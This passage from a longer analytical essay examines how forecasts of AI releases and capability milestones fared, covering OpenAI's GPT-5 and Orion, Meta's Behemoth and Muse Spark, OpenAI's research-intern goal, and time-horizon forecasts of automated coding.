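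Companies that reached the limit would also have to wait for an unknown length of time. Before going further, they might have to achieve something such as a replacement for current methods of monitoring a model's reasoning, which is one example Pachocki gives. But he set no first limit or date, and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A company might be able to forecast when its next model would reach the limit but have no basis for forecasting when it could train the one after that.

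## GPT-5: a planned model whose contents changed

For more than two years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people forecast the release of GPT-5 as if it were a definite product, though OpenAI had decided little about it beyond the name. Because of that name, many people expected a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI first tried to make that jump by training a much larger model. When the results disappointed, it released that model as GPT-4.5 and built GPT-5 differently.

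### The Orion project

Most of what outsiders know about the first attempt comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 20 December 2024, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). According to extracts published by OODA Loop, GPT-5 was code-named Orion, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see it around mid-2024. OpenAI had made at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each time the model fell short of the researchers' hopes. At best, Orion beat the models OpenAI was already selling, but by too little to justify the cost of running it. TechSpot, citing the same report, adds that the initial run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take an extremely long time. All of these details come from people the newspaper did not name.

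OpenAI staff later confirmed that the engineering was hard. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold jump and that no single cluster had enough computing power for it. The engineers had to train the model across several clusters at once.

Public forecasts in early 2024 were optimistic. A page on the forecasting site Manifold lists a Business Insider story, again from unnamed sources, that GPT-5 would arrive in the middle of the year. The page also quotes a March 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't know when GPT-5 was coming. He promised an "amazing new model" that year but didn't know what the company would call it.

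Altman settled Orion's name on 12 February 2025, in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog. OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, the company's last model that doesn't reason step by step before answering. GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's technology, including its reasoning model o3, which the company would no longer release separately. Fortune (2025) reported this as a plan to simplify a confusing range of products. When someone asked for dates, Altman answered "weeks / months".

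GPT-4.5 followed 15 days later. The plan for GPT-5 lasted seven weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports that Altman announced on 4 April that OpenAI would release o3 and another reasoning model, o4-mini, separately after all, with GPT-5 to follow in a few months. He wrote that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had originally thought, but that combining everything smoothly was harder than expected. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025) quotes another reason, that the company wanted enough capacity for the demand it expected.

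| Date | Forecast | What OpenAI had fixed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2024 | Microsoft expects the model around mid-2024 | A larger model, trained on more data | Unnamed sources |
| March 2024 | Release in mid-2024 | Training reportedly under way | Unnamed sources |
| March 2024 | No date for GPT-5, but some new model in 2024 | Not even the new model's name | Altman, interview |
| 20 December 2024 | No date, and doubt that it would work at all | A very large model; at least two runs had fallen short | Unnamed sources |
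| 12 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 in weeks, GPT-5 in months | Orion becomes GPT-4.5; GPT-5 will include o3 | Altman, post |
| 4 April 2025 | GPT-5 in a few months | A combined system, with o3 also sold separately | Altman, post |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about four months after the last of these forecasts. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a family of models plus a router, software that selects which model handles a question.

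Altman's forecasts were right but vague. "Months" for GPT-5 could have meant any time from April to the end of the year. His "weeks" for GPT-4.5 was more precise, probably because the model already existed and OpenAI had decided to release it whatever its shortcomings.

### How the public forecasts moved

Members of the public were forecasting the date all along. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened the day after GPT-4's release and drew 1,229 forecasters. The site combines their probabilities. On Manifold, people trade contracts with play money that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability.

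The table shows these forecasts over time. The middle half is the span of dates with a quarter of the probability before it and a quarter after it. Manifold gives probabilities by month, so the dates are calculated as if each month's probability were spread evenly across it. The fourth column is the wait until the end of the middle half divided by the wait until its beginning.

| Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Longest wait ÷ shortest | Remaining-work ratio of the median |
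|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, Metaculus | 25 August 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 2.9 | 0.41 |
| 20 September 2024, Manifold | 11 February 2025 | 4 January 2025 to some time after February | Unknown | 0.45 |
| 13 April 2025, Manifold | 6 August 2025 | 22 June to 11 September 2025 | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| 12 July 2025, Manifold | 16 August 2025 | 1 to 31 August 2025 | 2.5 | 1.35 |

The 2023 figures deserve caution. They come from Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), a version of the question that depended on an unrelated event, and such side questions usually attract few forecasters. Another Metaculus version, linked to whether a bill limiting language models would come before Congress, had a median of 17 November 2025, with 36% of the probability after mid-May 2026.

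In the autumn of 2024 the forecasts moved later but showed no sign of narrowing. In September, traders in Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* gave a 62% chance of release before March 2025. That fell to 28% by 29 November and 15% by 16 December. Each month without a launch was evidence against an early release, and traders already thought one unlikely when the Wall Street Journal reported Orion's trouble on 20 December.

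By April 2025 traders had a much clearer idea of when GPT-5 would be released. Those in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* gave a 91% chance of release that year, and their median was one day off the actual date. The readings before and after are four months apart, and Altman's roadmap, the release of GPT-4.5 and Altman's April revision all came between them, so we can't tell which mattered most. The median's accuracy was also partly luck. Two days earlier, traders in Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* had thought May the most likely month, with a median of about 20 June. Both markets had fewer than 40 traders, and their medians were almost seven weeks apart even though traders had read the same announcements.

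In July, the middle half of Manifold's forecast for the release date spanned only a month, compared with almost nine months at the end of 2023. But release was also much closer. As a proportion of the wait until release, the range narrowed only a little between the end of 2023 and April, and it was no narrower in July than in April. Little found the same pattern at Landmark Graphics.

Forecasts narrowed for the last time in response to hints from OpenAI. They were good forecasts, but people made them by watching for signs that a finished product was about to appear. In the week of the release, traders on Polymarket, a real-money market, put the chance of a launch by 10 August at 75%. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes the rise in the odds to Altman's podcast appearance, his comments on X and leaks to the press, and mentions speculation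 that insiders were buying. The last Metaculus median was 14 August, and the median on a second question, Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), was 12 August.

The community's forecasts look less impressive over the whole life of the main Metaculus question. Their average score was 7, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over all the permitted dates scores zero. The 2023 median was almost a year too early, and assuming that the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would repeat would have been more accurate. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* dates GPT-3 to June 2020 and GPT-4 to March 2023, a gap of 33 months. Another 33 months would have put GPT-5 in December 2025, four months too late.

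One success doesn't make that a reliable rule, and forecasters can also predict dates that are too late. In November 2025, 17 people on Metaculus gave a median of 27 May 2027 for GPT-6, and the middle half of the forecast range began on 27 October 2026. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, before that range began.

### What the early cost forecasts priced

The half a billion dollars often quoted for Orion was an estimate. According to the Journal, public and private estimates suggest that a six-month training run can cost around that much in computing alone. Slashdot reported this as the cost of each of OpenAI's two runs, which would total a billion dollars. The original figure supports that total only if both runs lasted about six months.

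Half a billion dollars over six months is $2.7 million a day. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's final run, about $390 million over 122 days, give a similar rate of $3.2 million a day. The two totals differ mainly because the first assumes a longer run.

A 2023 estimate of GPT-5's cost would probably have started from its predecessors. Each new GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. That would take about 700 million GPU-hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1.4 billion and take nearly ten months on 100,000 chips.

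Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training instead of following the old pattern, so GPT-5's final run needed less compute than GPT-4.5's. This judgement comes from outside OpenAI, but if it is right and GPT-5's run cost no more than $390 million, the forecast based on the old pattern was at least 3.6 times too high. Correct arithmetic and chip prices would not have prevented the error, because the forecaster would still have priced a training recipe that OpenAI didn't use.

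Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, so a forecast of the whole development cost could have erred in the opposite direction. The total also depends on whether Orion's training runs are counted as failed attempts at GPT-5 or as the development of GPT-4.5. GPT-5 looks far cheaper if they are counted toward GPT-4.5.

Neither total covers the cost of serving the model to customers, which apparently helped determine what OpenAI did with Orion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and hadn't decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to outside developers long term. A developer could forecast the training run correctly and still end up with a model too expensive to sell widely.

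### A failed forecast or a different project?

In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, takes OpenAI's failure to build GPT-5 as evidence that making models bigger had stopped working. He reasons that OpenAI had strong competitors and billions of dollars, so it had every reason to build the model, but it still hadn't after nearly two years of anticipation.

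The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, disagrees about the last step. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so their results can be used to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its scores were on or above that trend. In this account, GPT-4.5 performed roughly as well as its size implied, but researchers had meanwhile found cheaper ways to improve models at other stages of training.

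Both can be partly right, because a model can follow its scaling curve and still miss its developer's target. The old pattern suggests the target was out of reach from the start. If each full GPT step meant a hundredfold increase in compute, a tenfold increase was half a step on a logarithmic scale, and GPT-4.5 was a fair name for the result. OpenAI could have hoped that better methods would supply the other half. But nobody had defined the target as a score, so nobody could check whether the planned resources were enough to reach it.

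OpenAI's standard for success may also have risen. Transformer reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, a model that would have seemed a triumph in 2023 was a disappointment by 2025 because of a competitor's progress.

Microsoft reportedly expected the model around the end of June 2024. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 eight and thirteen months later, respectively. The change of plan therefore accounts for at most about five months of the delay. Even if GPT-4.5 counts as the model Microsoft was waiting for, the original forecast was a bad one, about eight months too early.

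The September 2024 Manifold forecast is more accurate when measured against Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. Its median was 11 February 2025, and GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February, so the remaining-work ratio is 0.90 instead of the 0.45 for GPT-5. That may be a coincidence, but someone with a good idea of when OpenAI would finish the large model could have made this forecast and lost the bet because the model wasn't released as GPT-5.

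Such a person would have lost because of the rules. The Manifold market allowed for a different name only if OpenAI made clear that the model was the one everybody had expected to be called GPT-5. Altman had said that GPT-5 was still to come, so trading continued. Under RAND's question, which asked about a release in 2023, a successor to GPT-4 counted under any name, but an update such as "GPT-4.5" did not. RAND had foreseen that name, but not that OpenAI would give it to its most ambitious model. In both cases OpenAI's choice of name could decide whether a forecast was right, and the company could choose after seeing the results.

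Still, the redefinition only partly excuses the early forecasts. OpenAI changed the project because the first recipe had disappointed, and a forecast in 2023 needed to include the possibility of such a disappointment. The Metaculus forecasters did include it to some extent. Their median was August 2024, but they put a quarter of the probability after 10 February 2025 and only 6% after mid-May 2026, which leaves roughly one chance in five for the period in which GPT-5 appeared.

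## Meta's Behemoth and Avocado: a release that waited on rivals' performance

OpenAI could change what GPT-5 contained, but it could not control what other companies released in the meantime. A developer that wants its model to be among the best has a capability target that competitors can raise at any time. Meta was in this position in 2025 and early 2026 with two models, Behemoth and Avocado. It abandoned Behemoth, and Avocado's expected release moved from the end of 2025 to March 2026 and then to May.

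### Behemoth

Behemoth was the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) previewed it on 5 April, the day the company released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta was still training it, but claimed it already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

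The length of the training run was easy to estimate. Meta used about 32,000 chips and got 390 trillion operations a second out of each. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Llama 4 data collection, it needed about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That comes to 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days, and would cost $74 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The release date was much less certain. According to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, Meta first planned to release Behemoth at a developer conference in April, then in June, then in the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, and others worried that it wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims. Meta declined to comment. Nusca (2025) points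 out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that the company had never publicly committed to a date, so the dates it missed were internal targets.

Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, according to a New York Times report of July 2025 summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. The teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests after Meta created a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. By August, Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and started another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Some of the spending was still useful, because Meta had used Behemoth as a teacher model and trained Maverick to imitate its predictions.

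### Avocado's changing dates

The new model's code name was Avocado. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company's next models would "push the frontier in the next year or so". On 9 December, CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported that many people at Meta had expected Avocado before the end of the year, but that Meta now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. CNBC's unnamed sources said Meta was still testing the model's performance to make sure people would receive it well. A Meta spokesperson said that training was going to plan, with "no meaningful timing changes". Both accounts could be true if employees had only assumed the earlier date. A day later, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave the date as "sometime next spring".

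Meta finished pretraining Avocado at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* describes a memo in which a Meta product manager called Avocado the company's most capable pretrained model. The manager also claimed that it used computing power ten times as efficiently as Maverick and a hundred times as efficiently as Behemoth.

The fullest account of what happened next is a New York Times report of 12 March 2026, which The Indian Express reprinted. Its sources, who weren't authorised to speak publicly, said that Wang's team began post-training in January and set a mid-March release date. In internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, however, Avocado fell short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5, released in March 2025, but not Gemini 3.0, released that November, which put it between four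 and twelve months behind Google. Meta postponed the release until at least May, and the leaders of its AI division discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for Meta's products. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

Meta's spokesman, Dave Arnold, neither confirmed nor denied the new date. He said the next model would be "good" but, more importantly, would show how fast Meta was progressing, and that people would see it "very soon". Zuckerberg had told investors much the same in January, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026). When an analyst asked about the path to a frontier model that year, he said he had nothing concrete to add. On the same call, Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026. The top of that range is 17% above the bottom, so Meta was far more definite about its spending than about when it would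 have a frontier model.

### Muse Spark arrives early

Meta released a model called Muse Spark on 8 April, less than four weeks after the New York Times report. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identifies it as the model code-named Avocado, while Deccan Herald describes it as part of a family of models known inside Meta as Avocado. Meta said that Muse Spark was small and fast by design and that larger models were in development. Muse Spark may therefore not have been the exact model that fell short in the March tests.

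The table compares the forecasts with the outcome, assuming both refer to the same model. It uses the last day of the first quarter for the December forecast and 1 May as the earliest date in the March forecast. It also assumes that the team set its own target in mid-January.

| Forecast | Expected release | Days forecast | Days taken | Remaining-work ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | By the end of March | 112 | 120 | 0.93 |
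| January 2026 | Mid-March | 59 | 83 | 0.71 |
| 12 March 2026 | May at the earliest | At least 50 | 27 | At least 1.85 |

The forecasts became less accurate as the work advanced. The December forecast was only eight days too early, although Meta hadn't yet finished pretraining, while the March forecast was at least 23 days too late, even with only post-training left. Some of this may be luck, and the first and last rows use the dates of press reports, which may have come out well after the decisions they describe. But the forecasts show no sign of narrowing around the right date as Meta completed more of the project.

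Perhaps the sources were wrong or out of date in March. Arnold's "very soon" was vaguer than their forecast but turned out to be a better guide. Post-training may also have gone unexpectedly well in the last few weeks, or Meta may have decided to release the model without catching up. The scores collected by Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, fit the last explanation:

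| Model | GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7% |
| Muse Spark | 89.5% |

Google had replaced Gemini 3.0 with a newer version by then, so Meta faced a higher standard than in the tests that reportedly caused the delay. A Meta executive told Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. If Meta had been waiting to match its rivals in every area, it released the model before doing so. But it may never have officially required that, since Zuckerberg had been preparing investors since January for a model that was merely good.

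The New York Times' sources blamed the March delay on Avocado's performance. Safety testing seems an unlikely reason, although it held up a later Muse model.

### Predictable training with an unpredictable release

By March Meta had finished pretraining, traditionally the most expensive stage of a final run. It hasn't published how much compute post-training took, so it may not have used most of the total by then, but its recipe was largely settled. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to small models to check the pretraining recipe, and reports that reinforcement learning then delivered "smooth, predictable gains". The source is promotional, but if it is accurate, Meta could have forecast Avocado's scores fairly well and still not known when they would be good enough.

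Meta found that the share of training problems the model solved rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so each doubling of the steps added the same number of points. Suppose each doubling adds 3 points, and a team expects to match its best rival after two months of reinforcement learning. If the rival then releases a model that scores 3 points higher, the team will need four months in total, or eight months if the new model scores 6 points higher.

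A forecaster who knows this curve perfectly, but thinks the rival could improve by 0 to 6 points, therefore has to give a range of two to eight months. The top of that range is four times the bottom, the same ratio as in AACE International's widest range for a construction project that engineers have barely begun to design. With a fixed target, the forecaster could have said two months.

Competitors also improve in sudden steps, on dates they don't announce long in advance. A model as good as Avocado was in March 2026 would have beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 in October 2025 but lost to Gemini 3.0 in December.

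The choice of rivals and tests also matters. Muse Spark came last of the four models on GPQA Diamond, but Kahn reports that it came first on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions, with 42.8%. Meta could reasonably have called it ready or not ready, depending on which result its executives cared about. Three weeks after the launch, an analyst asked Zuckerberg how he would judge whether Meta's spending was on the right path. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he was watching whether Meta was on track to build "leading models and leading products", a standard that doesn't specify the rivals, test or score a forecaster should use.

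Avocado wasn't the first model that Meta judged against its competitors. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) cites a report that the company had repeatedly delayed Llama 4, partly because it feared that the model would lag behind OpenAI's in some features. (The reported doubts about Behemoth were more about how little it improved on Meta's own earlier models.)

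Meta could have made its target easier to forecast by fixing it in advance, for example by promising to release Avocado once it beat Gemini 3.0 on five named tests. But if Google had released something better first, customers would have had little reason to care that Avocado beat the older model. A company competing for those customers has a good reason to set its target relative to rivals' latest models, even though this makes its schedule less certain.

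### The developer interface

Muse Spark first appeared in Meta's own app and website. Developers wanted an application programming interface (API), which would let them build the model into their own products. In April Meta gave selected users a private preview, and Wang told other developers to expect access "soon".

Nearly two months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the API several times and, as of 2 June, had no planned release date, according to people familiar with the matter. A Meta spokesman responded the next day that the company was testing it with partners and planned to release it that month. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) announced a public preview in a post dated 8 July, three months after Wang had said "soon", and press reports followed on 9 July. The spokesman's forecast allowed at most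 27 days for a release that took about 35, a ratio of 0.77. That is fairly accurate, but he made the forecast when partners were already testing the API.

The model behind the API had also changed. According to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (Willison, 2026), the updated version released in July was the first Spark model to offer an API. Someone in April might have forecast when the general public could build on the original Muse Spark, but Meta replaced that model before giving the public API access, much as OpenAI had redefined GPT-5.

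Meta may have waited for the update because the April model was weak at coding, an ability that many developers pay for. When the API came out, an analyst quoted by Varghese and Paul said it could help Meta earn money from developers if version 1.1 was competitive with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Meta claimed the new version beat Google's latest Gemini release on coding and reasoning tests. It still trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

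Zuckerberg emphasised low cost and promised "aggressive pricing". Meta can schedule a price cut much more easily than a lead over rivals in coding, because it can lower its own price whenever it is willing to accept less revenue. But Weiss notes that Meta didn't say when the preview would become a full release.

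## Dated capability goals: OpenAI's research intern and forecasts of automated coding

By March 2026 Meta had largely settled how it would build Avocado, but it had never said exactly how good the model had to be. In October 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, set a target month for reaching a particular ability without saying which models or methods would produce it. Independent forecasters make the same kind of prediction when they name the year in which AI will be able to replace a company's programmers.

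### The research intern

OpenAI announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026. The interns would use significant computing power and meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers. Altman called the date plausible but warned that the company might be totally wrong and had missed goals badly before. He also wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

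Neither man said which tasks an intern would have to do, but OpenAI's descriptions became more specific as the deadline approached. The spring version comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* and the last from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Date | What the intern would be |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system that meaningfully speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a significant amount of compute |
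| Spring 2026 | A system that can take on tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | A system that completes well-defined research tasks while people direct it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days |

The spring version added a task length, which made the goal easier to check. By September OpenAI had also specified that the tasks would be well defined and that people would direct the work. It had dropped the requirement that the system speed anyone up. OpenAI made these changes when it already had a good idea of what its tools could do. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), a podcast from April, Pachocki said that for specific technical ideas OpenAI had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together.

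On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It had used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and success rates had generally risen between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

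Given that figure, the agents would have finished fewer than half of these tasks without help even if they had succeeded at every one. If they succeeded at 70%, they finished fewer than 35% without help. These tasks were also shorter than the "few days" in the definition. The figure may slightly understate what the newest models can do alone, because the agents improved during the six months it covers and because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have managed anyway.

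Much of the other evidence is about how heavily researchers used the agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it had much more computing power by then. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

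### How much the date proves

OpenAI's goal of the end of September 2026 was 337 days after the livestream, and the company declared success after 313 days, on 6 September. The forecast-to-actual ratio is therefore 1.08, one of the best of the cases so far. But the 313 days count to the date OpenAI published its claim, and nobody outside the company can tell when the system first met the definition, or whether it met the definition people had in mind in 2025.

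Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. The criticism is fair, but the goal still had substance. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. Although he works for the company, he knows human interns well. They need supervision too, so needing frequent intervention doesn't by itself disqualify an AI system.

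Still, the goal's loose wording probably explains much of OpenAI's apparent success in meeting it. The published figures give no reason to think OpenAI would have met a stricter goal by September, such as a 2025 promise that its system would complete half of a fixed list of two-day research tasks without help. The agents were finishing fewer than half of much shorter tasks alone. Under the original wording, OpenAI would have needed to show that the intern made research meaningfully faster. It says that many of its staff have this impression, but that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as measures such as the amount of code they write.

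OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the livestream, Altman said he would rather define and set a date for a true automated researcher than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pachocki described the system there as fully automated and able to deliver larger research projects autonomously, and in April he said it would work for longer than an intern and need less specific instructions. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". A system that completes month-long projects but needs correcting every week could meet that description but not the original one.

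The date stayed the same for those 11 months, and OpenAI gave no range around it, so there is no way to tell whether the company became more certain. Meeting the date also depends on the company's willingness to proceed. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to self-improving AI safely, and that it will slow or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes the industry will slow down.

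### From time horizons to an automated coder

Outside forecasters can't see OpenAI's internal results, so many extrapolate from public tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

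The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these horizons in the research behind *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario of April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, a company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

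Their simpler method needs a current horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Eli Lifland started from 15 minutes, the longest task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. For the doubling time he and Nikola Jurkovic used 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the formula gives:

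| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Months at 4.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 |

The top of Lifland's range for the required horizon is 14,400 times the bottom, but the longest wait is only 2.5 times the shortest, because each doubling adds as much to the horizon as all the earlier ones combined. His range for the doubling time matters more, giving waits of 41 to 147 months when the required horizon is fixed at ten years.

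The shape of the trend matters more still. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. For a ten-year horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months, these give waits of 73, 37 and 168 months. (The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, for the time needed to make agents cheap and fast, and for companies having better models than they release.)

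If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The forecasters defend this kind of curve by arguing that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. A physicist who commented on the group's later model objected that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. An ordinary exponential trend reaches ten years without becoming infinite. The objection seems right about what a superhuman coder needs, but the doublings could still speed up for a while, and existing data can't show whether they will.

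Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts when AI agents roughly match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. It then adds the time needed to overcome further obstacles, such as working in huge codebases, coordinating several projects and doing without automatic feedback. For the same list of obstacles, the median estimates add up to 33 months of progress at the 2024 rate for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The highest total is more than twice the lowest.

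Such models can also contain ordinary mistakes. The code for this method was supposed to gradually phase in AI's speed-up of AI research. In one example, research should have been going 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

### How the forecasts moved

The next table lists the group's forecasts, including Lifland's and Jurkovic's overall judgements from April 2025, which allow for factors outside their models. Later forecasts are for an "automated coder", a somewhat lower standard. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

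| Forecast made | Forecaster | Ability | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | Three FutureSearch forecasters | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| End of 2025 | The group's new model | Automated coder | 2031 | – |
| End of 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2029 | – |
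| Mid-2026 | Kokotajlo, calculated from his inputs | Automated coder | Spring 2028 | – |
| Mid-2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 | – |

The medians moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. Some of this movement had little to do with new AI systems. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland changed the time-horizon model in response to feedback, which moved its median from 2027 to 2029 and the end of its 80% range from 2039 to 2052. At the end of the year, the group replaced the model. In replies to readers, an author at the AI Futures Project, evidently Kokotajlo, wrote that he and Lifland preferred different settings.

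One of those settings was the horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland put it at about 125 years and Kokotajlo at three years. At a steady four months per doubling, that difference shifts the forecast date by about 22 months, though the model doesn't assume a steady pace. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement to one year, which at the same pace brings the date forward by about six months. He could change his forecast that much just by changing his mind about what METR's tasks measure, even if no AI had improved.

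By mid-2026 the group had become uneasy about this weakness and had added other methods. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

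This target is easier to interpret, but nobody knows the starting point well, whereas someone planning a data centre knows how many buildings are already standing. Kokotajlo took an uplift of 1.04 as a rough lower bound, from a study by METR, which thought its figures were too low. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees may exaggerate how much their own company's tools help them. If everything else stays the same, a true uplift of 1.04 means a wait of 44 months, and an uplift of 4 means 13 months.

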